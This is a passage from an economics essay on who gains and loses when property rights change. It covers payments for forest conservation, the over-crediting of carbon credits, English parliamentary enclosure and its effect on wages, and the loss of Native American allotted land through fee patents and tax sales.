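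Winners rarely compensate losers among living people either, as defenders of the test can point out, but a tax office could send Jones a cheque, while no one could collect compensation from a hen. When the hens are the winners, a positive total in dollars means only that the analyst judges their gain to be larger than the human loss. She may well be right, but she could say so more clearly in units of wellbeing. Economists have developed methods that add up wellbeing directly, without imaginary payments, though Dusel and Wieck report that governments don't yet use them in practical appraisals. These methods would still need a figure for how a chicken's capacity for welfare compares with a person's.

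Leitzel and Shaikh suggest a first step that doesn't require that figure. Any appraisal of a policy that affects animals could state roughly how many it affects, whether it helps or harms them, and how much the effect would have to be worth to change the result. If a rule costs $10 million a year and gives 2 million hens more room, officials would have to say whether a year of extra room is worth $5 per hen.

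## Field trials and satellite studies of payments for ecosystems

A forest may be worth more standing than cleared in an official appraisal, but its owner can still make more money by clearing it. Payments for ecosystem services are meant to change that incentive. Someone who values what the forest does, such as storing carbon or keeping a river clean, pays the landholder on condition that the trees are left standing. James Salzman and colleagues counted 550 schemes active worldwide in 2018, with about $40 billion paid each year, as cited in *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness* (Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra, 2024).

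Costa Rica has run a national payment scheme since 1997. The state is the main buyer, through a forestry fund that receives water charges, part of the fuel tax and other money. The fund signs multi-year contracts with landholders and pays them tens of dollars per hectare each year. The forestry law of 1996 names four services: storing greenhouse gases, protecting water, protecting biodiversity and providing scenery. Nobody measures all four on each farm, but inspectors check that the forest is still there. A landholder who clears enrolled forest loses the remaining payments and may have to return earlier ones.

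### Paying for trees that would have stood anyway

The hard part is additionality, the protection a payment brings about beyond what would have happened without it. Suppose a government pays $50 a hectare to protect 100 hectares for a year, and the owners would have cleared 10 of them without the money. It spends $5,000 to save 10 hectares, so each hectare saved costs $500, or ten times the payment. In general,

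cost per hectare saved = payment per hectare ÷ share that owners would have cleared

If the owners then clear 2 extra hectares elsewhere, which researchers call leakage, the scheme saves only 8 hectares, at $625 each. The money also buys only a year's delay, because the owners can clear the land once the payments stop.

Costa Rica's early results were much worse than those in this example. The economists Juan Robalino and Alexander Pfaff estimated that between 1997 and 2000 the payments prevented clearing on at most 2 in every 1,000 enrolled hectares each year, so each hectare saved cost at least 500 times the yearly payment per hectare. Few landowners were clearing forest by then, and the 1996 law had banned turning forest into farmland, so the fund mostly paid people to obey the law. But the payments may have made landowners more willing to accept the ban. A comparison of paid and unpaid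 farms can't detect that benefit, because the ban applied to both.

### A lottery among Ugandan villages

A randomized trial can estimate what paid landholders would have done without the money, which nobody can observe directly. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in 121 villages in western Uganda, where people were clearing forest quickly for farmland, timber and charcoal. Public lotteries chose 60 of the villages. For two years, forest owners there could earn $28 a hectare per year if they left their trees standing and enrolled all of their primary forest. A local charity checked the land and paid the owners at the end of each year. The average owner had 2 hectares, so a typical participant could earn $56 a year, about 16% of the median household's income.

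Satellite images taken about a year and a half into the scheme showed that tree cover had fallen by 4.2% in the paid villages and 9.1% in the others. Jayachandran and colleagues found no sign that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land, though they couldn't rule out more cutting outside the region. By their estimates, the scheme paid out $37.80 and saved about a third of a hectare for each eligible owner. It therefore paid roughly $116 per hectare saved, only about twice what an owner could earn on a hectare over the two years.

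The effect is surprisingly large given that only 32% of eligible owners enrolled. Most of the others didn't know about the scheme or didn't understand it, and some feared it was a trick to take their land. The effect may be large because the people who joined had been planning to cut more trees than their neighbours, or because the scheme changed how whole villages treated their forests. Jayachandran and colleagues calculated that if the 32% had been the owners least likely to clear their land, the scheme would have saved no forest, even if they had all kept to the contract.

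The scheme spent $0.46, including running costs, for each tonne of carbon dioxide it delayed. We can't compare this directly with the cost of preventing a tonne permanently. Jayachandran and colleagues had no data from after the payments ended, so they assumed that owners would then cut trees faster than usual for four years until they had caught up. On that assumption, the benefit of the delay was 2.4 times its cost. If owners caught up immediately, the benefit would be only 0.8 times the cost. A permanent scheme with the same effect would prevent a tonne for about $2.60, against an official American estimate of $39 for the harm that a tonne does. The researchers called that extrapolation very tentative, but even a cost five times higher would be only a third of the estimated harm.

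### Contracts that cover the whole forest

The Ugandan owners had to enroll all their primary forest, while many schemes let landholders choose which parcels to enroll. Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues describe an owner with 20 hectares of forest who wants to clear 4. She enrolls the other 16, clears the 4 as planned, and collects payment for 16 hectares she had no plans to clear.

Researchers tested a stricter contract in the Lacandon rainforest in southern Mexico, where ranchers clear a lot of forest for cattle. The 64 landholders in the trial had all applied to the national scheme but missed out because the scheme lacked money. The researchers randomly offered about half of them the standard contract and the rest one that covered all their forest. Both contracts paid about $50 a hectare for one year, and anyone who broke the contract got nothing.

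| | Standard contract | All forest enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Landholders who complied | 91% | 71% |
| Forest cleared | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| Estimated cost per hectare saved | $2,143 | $448 |

Under the standard contract, owners cleared 1.9% of the forest they had wanted to enroll, but 28.8% of the forest they had wanted to leave out. The stricter contract almost halved clearing in the forest they had wanted to leave out. Fewer owners complied with it, but those who did kept forest that they had planned to clear.

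The costs in the last row are less certain than the rest. Every landholder in the trial was offered a contract, so Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues had to take the effect of the standard contract from earlier research, which suggested that it prevents clearing on 2.2% of enrolled land each year. The sample was also small. When they gave equal weight to each landholder instead of each patch of forest, the difference in total clearing was no longer statistically significant, because the gains came from people with a lot of forest. Owners might also refuse to commit their whole forest for the five years that the national scheme requires. Still, a scheme that lets people leave out the land they plan to clear will waste money, and the trial suggests that the waste can be very large.

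Good trials like these are rare. *Incentives for climate mitigation in the land use sector*, a systematic review of payment schemes in low- and middle-income countries, found that most evaluations had a high or critical risk of bias. The reviewers could not say with any certainty whether the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on the schemes had been worthwhile.

### Credits for clearing that never came

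Forest carbon credits let companies and individuals pay to protect distant forests. Under schemes known as REDD+, project developers protect a forest and sell one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they claim to have kept out of the air. Buyers use the credits to offset their emissions. The number of credits depends on a baseline, a forecast of how much forest people would have cleared without the project.

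Suppose a project forecasts that people will clear 1,000 hectares of forest over ten years, and they clear only 400. The project claims to have saved 600. If clearing in similar forests without a project shows that people would have cleared only 450, the project saved 50 hectares and claimed twelve times that amount. The credits for the other 550 hectares represent no reduction in clearing.

Someone who pays for bread and gets none will complain, but a company that buys carbon credits has little reason to, because it gets its certificate whether or not the trees were ever in danger. A generous baseline also makes certificates cheaper. The extra warming harms other people, many of whom are not yet born.

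In 2020, Thales West and three colleagues compared projects in the Brazilian Amazon with "synthetic controls". Each control was a weighted mix of unprotected areas where past clearing and other conditions resembled those of the project. National policy had sharply reduced Brazil's deforestation after 2004, but the projects' baselines relied on the higher earlier rates, so the projects probably took credit for reductions due to national policy.

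West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, then applied the method to six other countries that had not seen such a large national fall. They found evidence of reduced clearing at only six of the 26 sites they evaluated. They suggested that developers had forecast badly, kept the same baseline for ten years while conditions changed, or inflated the baseline to sell more credits. The University of Cambridge's *Millions of carbon credits are generated by overestimating forest preservation* reports the published estimate that only 5.4 million credits, about 6% of those expected from 18 projects, reflected real cuts in emissions. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects.

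### The replies and what followed

Verra, the organisation that certified the credits, replied in *Response to new West et al. study in Science magazine* (2023) that researchers could not judge all 93 of its registered projects from 24. In comments posted by ClimatePartner, a company that sells offsets, Verra also pointed out that two studies of the same 12 Brazilian projects had reached very different results. West and his colleagues found less forest loss in 33% of the projects, while the other study found less deforestation in 92%.

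Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) criticized the assessment in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Several of them worked for a forest-mapping company, and one sat on a Verra advisory group, but their criticisms deserve an answer on their merits. For one project in Congolese rainforest, three of the four comparison areas were mostly savanna. The project was meant to keep a logging concession inactive, but none of the comparison areas lay in a concession. A small change in how the method chose comparison areas also reversed the result for seven sites.

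They also argued that the satellite maps missed a lot of clearing. If a map detects only half the clearing and has no false positives, a project that saved 100 hectares will appear to have saved 50. Finally, they found two errors in the calculations, one of which was a comparison with the number of credits projects had forecast instead of the smaller number issued. Correcting both errors raised the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which still leaves about nine in ten unsupported.

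Later work covered more projects and used other methods. A 2025 study in *Science* by Tang and colleagues examined 52 projects in 14 countries. According to a summary by iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, about a third of the project areas had significantly less clearing than their synthetic controls, and 17% had more.

Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Thirty-six had reduced clearing, though usually by too little to rule out chance. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much protection as the evaluations supported. Without the nine biggest sellers, which caused much of the excess, the ratio was about 4.

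| Estimate | Share of claimed protection or credits that was real |
|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 6% |
| The same, after Mitchard and colleagues corrected the calculations | 10% |
| Tang and colleagues | 13% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 9% |

Swinfield and colleagues also tested the complaint about public maps. In 36 project areas, a public satellite map detected more clearing than the projects' own maps did, so clearing missed by public maps probably doesn't explain the gap. They could not repeat the test in the areas used to set the baselines, because projects rarely report clearing there. In the 17 projects that published maps of those areas, the land was easier to reach than the project forest and had already lost more trees. A baseline drawn from such land will exaggerate the risk of clearing in a remote forest.

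West co-wrote this synthesis, and two of the six evaluations are his, so it isn't a fully independent check. But it also includes evaluations that match small patches of forest one by one, as Mitchard and colleagues recommended. The critics were right that West's comparisons were unreliable for individual projects, but there is now strong evidence, contrary to their position, that the projects as a group sold far too many credits.

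The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports that the market has shrunk to about a quarter of its $2 billion peak in 2022, as buyers have noticed these problems. Newer rules take the choice of comparison area away from the project and give the analysis to outsiders who don't profit from extra credits. But most still forecast clearing from the previous five or six years, so a region could join just as its deforestation was about to fall anyway. Swinfield and colleagues propose issuing credits only after comparing the forest with similar unprotected land over the same years. This approach would produce fewer credits at higher prices, which is probably why sellers have been slow to adopt it.

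### Four dollars for every standing hectare

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil launched at the Belém climate summit in November 2025, proposes to avoid baselines by paying countries about $4 a year for each hectare of tropical forest still standing, as measured by satellite. A country loses the payment on at least 100 hectares for each hectare cleared, and countries that clear more than 0.5% of their forest a year don't qualify. Governments must pass on at least a fifth of the money to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

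Suppose a country with 10 million hectares of forest would normally clear 30,000 a year, but clears only 20,000 because of the scheme. It loses the payment on 2 million hectares and receives $32 million for the rest, so the facility has paid $3,200 for each of the 10,000 hectares saved. But the country gains only $400 for each hectare it spares, which may be too little to change its policy where cleared land is valuable.

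This rule looks wasteful by the test of additionality, but nobody can inflate a forecast, because the rule doesn't use one. It also rewards countries that have always looked after their forests. A strict additionality rule would pay them nothing because their trees are in no danger, and they might reasonably resent a system that pays only for forests somebody has threatened to destroy.

The money would come from investment returns. The plan was to raise $25 billion from governments and charities and $100 billion from private investors, then lend it at higher interest, mainly to developing countries. After paying the investors, the facility would give what remained to forest countries. To pay $4 a hectare on a billion hectares, a $125 billion fund would have to earn 3.2 percentage points more than it pays its backers. Forest countries would receive less in years when developing-country bonds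 did badly.

Governments had pledged about $6.7 billion by the end of the Belém conference, so the promoters went into 2026 with about a quarter of the public money they wanted. Some $3 billion of the pledges came from Norway, which made its money conditional on large contributions from others. If private investors put in four dollars for every dollar pledged, the fund would have about $34 billion, enough at the same margin to pay for roughly 270 million hectares.

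### Whose forest the buyer sees

In all these schemes the buyer decides which service to pay for, the landholder or government gets the money, and the forest is not a party to the agreement. Jayachandran and colleagues mention that deforestation in western Uganda threatens chimpanzees, but the benefit they valued in dollars was the delay in carbon emissions. The chimpanzees gained because they happened to live in trees that stored carbon. The same buyer would pay nothing for a grassland with rare birds and little carbon, and might even pay to replace it with a plantation of a single fast-growing species if that stored more carbon.

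Sellers of carbon credits often promise benefits for wildlife and local people as well as carbon savings. In a later review, West (2025) argues that most of the benefits carbon projects claim lack empirical support.

Paying forest owners can also hurt people without land. Ugandan owners in the paid villages patrolled their forests more and let fewer people in to gather firewood. Jayachandran and colleagues thought this very likely hurt poorer neighbours, whom owners had often allowed to collect wood or cut small trees for building. This resembles, on a small scale, what happened to people without land when landowners enclosed the commons.

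Paying a landholder not to clear a forest also assumes that she has the right to clear it. Some laws instead give rights to the ecosystem. In 2017, New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes of the river. Two guardians, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government, represent it. The river received the parts of its bed that the state had owned, and the government put NZ$30 million into a fund for its health. Unlike forests in carbon schemes, the river therefore has its own fund and guardians with a legal duty to it. But parliament left existing private rights in place, and a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the river's headwaters.

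In 2022, Spain gave similar status to the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon where fertiliser from nearby farms had fed algae and led to mass deaths of fish. The law recognises the lagoon's right to exist and to be protected and restored, and anyone can go to court on its behalf. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024. Under a payment scheme, someone would pay the farmers to use less fertiliser. If people can enforce the lagoon's rights, the farmers have to bear that cost themselves, so unlike paid landholders, they have good reason to fight the law.

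Legal rights also remove the need to find a buyer for the service. A lagoon's advocates can defend a fish that nobody would pay to see. They still have to decide what is good for the lagoon, and they may disagree about whether to dredge it, for example. Courts are also slow and usually act after the damage has occurred.

The writer Jonathan Ledgard has proposed giving some animals money. For example, a trust could hold funds for a group of gorillas and pay local people who removed snares or left food plants alone. The gorillas' needs could then affect what people nearby find profitable, much as the $4 did for each of the hungry villagers. Unlike the villagers, who chose bread for themselves, the gorillas would need a trustee to infer from their health and behaviour what to buy, and donors or a court to check that the money was spent on them.

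## Land and wage records of the enclosure of commons

When the Ugandan forest owners let fewer people in, their neighbours lost firewood they had gathered for free but had no legal right to. English villagers suffered similar losses over a much larger area through enclosure, the conversion of land used in common into exclusive private property. Landowners had already been enclosing land for centuries before Parliament became heavily involved. Turner (1986), in *Parliamentary Enclosures*, calculates that Parliament enclosed 18% of England in two bursts of about 20 years each, in the 1760s and 1770s and during the wars with France. Historians still disagree about whether enclosure created a class of people with nothing to sell but their labour.

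### Who could use a common

Common land had owners. The lord of the manor owned the rough pasture, known as the waste, and individuals owned scattered strips in the open fields where the village grew its grain. A common right let someone use land for a particular purpose without owning or renting it. The main right was grazing, on the waste and, after the harvest, on the fields and hay meadows. Other rights let people cut turf or gorse for fuel, or dig clay and stone for building.

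Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *Who had access to common land?*, explains that people held common rights through either land in the common fields or a cottage that carried a right. The manor court limited the number of animals each holder could graze. A cottage right usually covered two cows and perhaps six to ten sheep, while a farmer might graze one cow for every 30 acres he held.

Poorer villagers also used land by custom alone. After the harvest, women and children gleaned, or picked up the grain the reapers had dropped. In 1788 the Court of Common Pleas ruled that the common law gave nobody a right to glean, but people in many villages carried on.

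Shaw-Taylor suggests that perhaps half of England and Wales was common land in 1500. *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839* (Clark and Clark, 2001) uses a sample of land owned by charities to estimate the share in England at about a third in 1500 and 27% in 1600. By then most commons had limits that excluded anyone without a formal right. Waste that the landless could use made up only 4% of the country, and most of it was poor land.

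Shaw-Taylor traced who owned and rented the cottages with common rights in several Midland villages. Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire had 53 such cottages in 1798. Labourers made up 64% of the men but owned only 2–3% of these cottages and made up 13–18% of the tenants. Farmers rented 69%, and some had as many as five. Results from other villages were similar, and Shaw-Taylor concludes that about 85% of farm labourers had no access to common land by the end of the eighteenth century.

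### From petition to award

Before Parliament became involved, enclosing a whole parish required every landowner to agree. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, describe how an act of Parliament let the larger owners overrule the rest. Owners who wanted to enclose hired a lawyer to draft a bill and pinned a notice to the church door on three summer Sundays. They then sent Parliament a petition listing every landowner, the value of each holding, and whether its owner agreed.

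Parliament usually expected support for an enclosure from the owners of three quarters or four fifths of the land by value. If a squire owned £8,000 of land in a parish and forty smallholders owned £50 each, the squire held four fifths of the total and could meet the requirement even if all forty objected. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote in 1911 that "the suffrages were not counted but weighed". People who used the common without owning property did not count toward the requirement, although they could attend the public meeting.

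A committee of MPs, mostly from the same part of the country, checked the bill against Parliament's rules and heard objections. About a fifth of enclosure bills failed. If a bill passed, commissioners, usually three, and a surveyor went to the parish, mapped it, and invited people to prove their claims. The commissioners then divided the land into compact private farms, laid out new roads, abolished the common rights, and published their decision, known as the award. In Kingston Deverill, this took from June 1782 to August 1785.

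The new owners had to pay for the lawyers, the survey, the roads and the fences. Heldring and colleagues cite an average cost of at least £12 an acre. At that rate, a farmer with 20 acres owed £240, almost five years' income. Defenders of enclosure have put the cost at £2 to £3 an acre, or about one year's income for the same farmer. Turner treats £12 as the high end once fencing is included. Even at the lower cost, a farmer who couldn't borrow could have been forced to sell.

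### More output and lower wages

In 1974 the American economist Martin Weitzman compared land that anyone can use with the same land under a private owner. The course notes *Property rights and wages in general equilibrium* present his argument and related work by Paul Samuelson and Jon Cohen.

Suppose 100 people can work either on a common or for employers elsewhere. If L people use the common, each takes home the average product, 20 − 0.1L. If M people work elsewhere, employers pay each of them 20 − 0.1M. People move until they earn the same in both places, which happens when 50 are on the common and everyone earns 15.

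That is too many people on the common. The fiftieth person takes home 15 but adds only about 10 to the total, because crowding costs each of the other 49 about 0.1. Elsewhere the same person would add about 15. An owner who controls the land has a reason to notice this. She hires people only as long as each one adds at least the wage, so she stops when

20 − 0.2L = 20 − 0.1 × (100 − L)

which gives L = 33.3. The other 16.7 people have to find work elsewhere, and they push the wage down for everybody.

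| | Open common | Enclosed |
|---|---|---|
| People working on the land | 50 | 33.3 |
| Wage | 15 | 13.3 |
| Total earnings of all 100 workers | 1,500 | 1,333 |
| Rent to the landowner | 0 | 111 |
| Profit of employers elsewhere | 125 | 222 |
| Total output | 1,625 | 1,667 |

Output rises by 42, while workers lose 167. The employers elsewhere gain 97 without having enclosed anything, because labour is now cheaper. The notes suggest that workers could gain from enclosure if they all became equal shareholders in the land. But in this example, an equal share of the rent would give each worker only 1.1, for a total of 14.4, so they would also need some of the employers' extra profit to get back to 15.

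The landowner's rent of 111 is also much larger than the gain in output, so a wasteful enclosure can still be profitable for her. If lawyers and fences cost 60, she would make 51 by enclosing, but the country would be 18 poorer.

How far wages fall depends on how easily the rest of the economy absorbs the displaced workers. If employers elsewhere would hire any number of people at 15, nobody's wage would fall and the owner's rent would equal the gain in output. Better farming on the enclosed land can also protect wages. In *Free Access versus Private Property in a Resource*, De Meza and Gould (1987) found several cases in which everyone who loses free access ends up better off, even without compensation. In the example, enclosure would have to make the land 50% more productive for the owner to keep all 50 workers at a wage of 15.

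Baker and Conning (2023), in *A Model of Enclosures*, object that models like Weitzman's assume that enclosure costs nothing, and that communities usually regulate their commons. The second point matters a lot for England, where manor courts had limited grazing for centuries. Suppose the court already admits only 33.3 people to the common in the example. Each of them earns 16.7, and everyone else earns 13.3. Enclosure then adds nothing to output and only moves 111 from the commoners to the landowner. The people already excluded from the common lose nothing.

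Baker and Conning also show that one enclosure can encourage the next if the main reason to enclose is to capture rent from existing users. In Weitzman's setting, for instance, displaced workers bring wages down, which makes enclosing the remaining commons more profitable.

### Yields, rents and the size of holdings

A simple comparison of land records from enclosed and unenclosed parishes is a misleading test of whether enclosure raised output. Many parishes that never applied to Parliament had already enclosed much of their land by private agreement, so they may have had high yields and little to gain from an act.

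Heldring and colleagues dealt with this by using differences in strictness between parliamentary committees. For each parish, they calculated what share of the petitions from the 350 nearest parishes passed, since those petitions would have faced much the same local MPs. A parish was more likely to be enclosed if more of the petitions from nearby parishes succeeded. If the committees' strictness was unrelated to the quality of farming in that parish, any difference in yields between strict and lenient areas should come from enclosure.

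Using surveys from the 1830s, Heldring and colleagues estimated that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. That figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly 8% to more than 80%. It also applies only to parishes where the committee's attitude could make a difference, and these had more to gain than most. The estimate for an average parish is about 10–11%. The results could be misleading if good farming regions also had lenient committees, but the researchers found no link between the pass rate and a parish's wealth in 1525 or its suitability for wheat. Their result held when they ignored the nearest 100 parishes, but disappeared when they ignored many more.

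In *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992), the economic historian Robert Allen compared open and enclosed parishes and found wheat yields only 1.9% higher in the enclosed ones. Heldring and colleagues think the difference was so small because his comparison didn't allow for earlier private enclosure. But Allen also doubted the benefits because farming in the south Midlands, which he studied most closely, had already become much more productive under the open fields. He suggested that landowners enclosed for the rent, because the land had become valuable.

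Heldring and colleagues report that rents rose by about 25% on plots owned by charities. Assuming that land receives 30% of income and that wages and prices stay the same, they estimate that productivity rose by about 7.5%. Weitzman's model is a reason to be cautious about this estimate, because in the model rents rise partly at workers' expense. Allen interpreted higher rents with unchanged productivity as a transfer from farmers to landlords.

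I would put the likely gain in an average parish at around a tenth, with much larger gains where the old system had worked badly. According to Turner, farmers in Oxfordshire adapted their open fields so well that they put off enclosure for decades, while rigid rules kept farmers in neighbouring Buckinghamshire from growing more grass.

The evidence on land ownership after enclosure is less divided. Heldring and colleagues estimate that enclosure raised the Gini index of land values within a parish by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74. In Barton-upon-Humber, three families owned 63% of the parish after enclosure. Some of their land came as compensation for tithes, the share of the harvest that farmers had owed them. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Heldring and colleagues also cite earlier research that found the number of small landowners in Northamptonshire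 fell by 21% in parishes after enclosure and didn't change in parishes that stayed open.

### Where the wage labourers came from

Karl Marx argued in the first volume of *Capital* (1867) that enclosure was a form of robbery by act of Parliament. He said it "set free" the country people to become a proletariat for industry, a class that owns nothing and lives by wages. The Hammonds and the historian E. P. Thompson later gave similar accounts, though most historians now think the process involved little corruption.

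In *Enclosure and Labour Supply in the Industrial Revolution* (1953), J. D. Chambers disputed Marx's account. He argued that enclosed villages needed more workers, first to plant hedges and dig ditches and then to farm the land more intensively, and that the number of small owners rose. He argued that people went to the towns because the population was growing faster than rural work.

Turner explains why the count of owners misled Chambers. Suppose a village has 10 landowners and eight cottagers who own a common right but no land. The commissioners give each cottager a small plot, so the village now has 18 landowners. If six of the cottagers soon sell, 12 are left. Chambers would count an increase from 10 to 12, although 18 people owned either land or a common right at the start. Such sales were common. In Buckinghamshire, 30–50% of the owners sold within two or three years of enclosure,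 while fewer than 20% would normally have sold in a decade.

Rising employment is also weak evidence that workers benefited from enclosure. In Weitzman's example, 50 people work for wages before enclosure and all 100 do afterwards, at lower pay. People who lose a cow or a source of fuel need more paid work, so employment may rise because they are worse off. Turner also doubts that enclosure created many lasting jobs. Before about 1780, landowners often turned ploughed fields into pasture, which needs fewer workers. But Turner agrees with Chambers that population growth was probably the main reason people moved to the towns.

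Jane Humphries's *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women* (1990) shifted attention from men's jobs to the work of women and children, who did much of the cow-keeping, fuel-gathering and gleaning, often in places where employers had little work for them. She calculated that a cow could be worth a large fraction of a labourer's yearly wages, so a family that lost its grazing came to depend more heavily on the husband's pay. Jeanette Neeson's *Commoners* (1993) described a wider group in Northamptonshire, including smallholders and landless villagers, who used the commons to stay partly independent of employers. Few of them could have lived entirely without trade, as Arrow and Debreu's proof assumes everyone can, but a family with its own milk and fuel could refuse low wages for longer.

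Shaw-Taylor questioned how many labourers ever kept a cow on the common. His *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2002) covers ten settlements in the south and east Midlands and finds that most labourers there had no common rights before enclosure, so the loss of such rights can't have made them dependent on wages.

Shaw-Taylor's evidence is a strong argument against the idea that parliamentary enclosure created the wage labourer, at least in the villages he studied, where labourers already lived mainly by wages. The evidence is from the end of the eighteenth century, so it doesn't show how they came to depend on wages. Labourers may have held more common rights earlier, though Shaw-Taylor says there is no positive evidence of it. His evidence also doesn't contradict Neeson's account of smallholders, who did have common rights and often lost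 them.

Census records only partly support Marx. Heldring and colleagues compared where people were born with where they lived in 1851. Enclosed parishes were more likely to send a large share of their migrants to the industrial north, but mostly because enclosure was common in counties near the north and people didn't move far. Migrants from enclosed parishes were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing.

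### Users without a legal title

The awards compensated the owners of common rights, who were often not the people using them. In Weston Turville, Shaw-Taylor's percentages imply that labourers owned one or two of the 53 cottages with rights and rented perhaps seven to ten. If an act had abolished those rights, the landlords would have received land as compensation and the tenants would have lost their grazing. A tenant might have bargained for a lower rent, but the award would not have required it.

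People who had gathered fuel or grazed a few geese by custom were in a weaker position than owners whose title the state ignored, who could at least point to a document. The enclosure commissioners interviewed villagers about who used the common and for what, but custom alone often wasn't enough to prove a claim. Because these users had no documents, their loss appears in few of the records that historians rely on.

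Heldring and colleagues' Gini index of land inequality also leaves out labourers who neither owned nor rented a plot, including any who had once cut turf on the waste. Clark and Clark found that the open waste was of little value, but they were measuring the value of land. Gorse from the waste may have been a poor family's only winter fuel even if it was worth almost nothing to a landlord.

Wage records can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose a family earns £20 a year in wages and gathers fuel and food worth £4 from the common. Enclosure ends the gathering, but the wife and children find some field work, and the family's wages rise to £22. An employer's accounts would show a 10% increase in wages, although the family is £2 a year poorer and works longer hours.

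## Case histories of owners who could not enforce their rights

Many English villagers who lost their grazing and fuel had no document to show the enclosure commissioners. In the early twentieth century, many Native American landowners lost their land even though they held trust patents, certificates in which the federal government promised that the land could not be taxed or sold for 25 years.

### Allotment and the tax bill

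Tribes held most reservations in common until 1887. That year the General Allotment Act, also called the Dawes Act, let the president divide reservations into private plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres. Supporters hoped that private property would turn Native people into settled farmers, and many also wanted land for settlers, railways and mines. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* puts Native holdings at 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

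About two thirds of the lost land was never allotted to individual tribal members. After handing out the plots, the government declared the rest of a reservation "surplus", and tribes ceded or sold 60 million acres of this land. Under the act, officials were supposed to negotiate these purchases, but in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty without the tribe's consent, so a tribe that refused to sell couldn't count on the courts for protection.

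Owners lost another 27 million acres under later laws. An act of 1902 let heirs sell the plots they inherited. Court-appointed guardians sold on behalf of children, and a single "competent" heir could demand the sale of a whole plot. The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior declare an owner competent and replace the trust patent with a fee patent, which gave the owner full title. The owner could then sell or mortgage the land, but had to pay tax on it.

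McMillen (2025), in *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, counts more than 32,000 fee patents issued between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres. Officials issued about 10,000 of them without the recipients' consent. By 1908 the Indian Office, the federal agency in charge, had found that 60% of people with fee patents had lost their land. In 1917 it nevertheless announced that everyone of half Indian ancestry or less would automatically get a fee patent.

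Full ownership was dangerous for people who had land but little cash. Suppose a family grows its own food on 160 acres worth $3,200 and has no cash for a $50 yearly tax. If they borrow the tax each year at 10% interest, they owe about $800 after ten years, and the lender can force a sale. They would keep $2,400 if the land sold for its full value, but at a hurried auction with a few local bidders it may sell for little more than the debt. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman who said the government had forced a patent on her, recalled in 1928, "We didn't have the money so had to sell our land."

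Some owners resisted and won. From 1916 Philip Wildshoe, Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo, of the Coeur d'Alene reservation in Idaho, refused their fee patents and would not pay the tax. The local agent told them all the Indians in the United States could meet in council for a year without changing the law. Wildshoe hired a lawyer, and in December 1920 the Interior Department's solicitor concluded that the owners were right. A federal appeals court agreed in 1923 that freedom from tax during the trust period was a property right that the government could not remove without the owner's consent.

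The ruling helped far fewer people than it might have. As McMillen explains, the commissioner of Indian affairs decided that anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land had given up their rights. Most of the people who were now landless had done this. The law had favored them, but the officials responsible for applying it were breaking it, and an owner needed a lawyer and several years of defiance to prove that.

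### The cost of land that nobody can sell

Congress froze the remaining trust plots in 1934, so some families still hold land they can't sell without federal approval, next to plots with full title. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, used satellite images to compare the two. Because officials may have converted the better plots first, the researchers compared plots within small neighbourhoods where the land was alike. They also used the fact that children who received plots late were less likely to get full title before 1934, for reasons unrelated to the soil.

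Full title increased use of the land by about half a standard deviation. *Property rights, land use and economic development* (2023), a University of Wisconsin–Madison summary of later results, covers about 91,000 parcels. Those with full title were 13% more likely to have buildings and had 35% more land under cultivation. One reason is that banks rarely lend against land they can't seize. Another is that inheritance divides ownership among many people. If every owner leaves three children, a plot has 81 owners after four generations. A rent of $1,600 a year then gives each of them about $20, so few will spend much time negotiating with the other 80.

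These results are good evidence that the restrictions are costly, but they don't show that the original owners would have been better off without them. Satellite images show crops and buildings but not who gets the income. If a family lost its plot in a tax sale in 1919 and a settler's grandson now irrigates it, the comparison counts that plot as a success for full title. Dippel and colleagues also found that, since 1974, building has grown about as fast on tribally owned land as on plots with full title, so private sale isn't the only way to make land useful.

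Owners who rely on an agency to protect their rights also depend on its staffing. The Bureau of Indian Affairs handles leases, appraisals and estates on trust land. *Land Tenure and Other Institutional Barriers Limit Native American Agriculture*, published in *Choices*, reports that the bureau lost another 11% of its staff in 2025, so farmers wait even longer for its paperwork.

### The Osage and their guardians

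The Osage of Oklahoma had a much more valuable asset than most allottees. They had bought their reservation from the Cherokee in the 1870s, and the 1887 act did not apply to them. When they divided the surface into private plots under a separate act of 1906, the tribe kept the oil and gas in common. The federal government held these minerals in trust and paid the income to the holders of 2,226 equal shares, called headrights, according to the American Bar Association. The yearly payment per person rose from $221 in 1915 to $12,400 in 1923, according to the website Famous Trials.

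The courts protected Osage title quite strictly. In *In re Denison* (1930), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma rejected the view that a certificate of competency let an Osage dispose of any property he liked. In a 1941 ruling published by Justia, an Oklahoma court held that creditors could not take a dead woman's restricted land.

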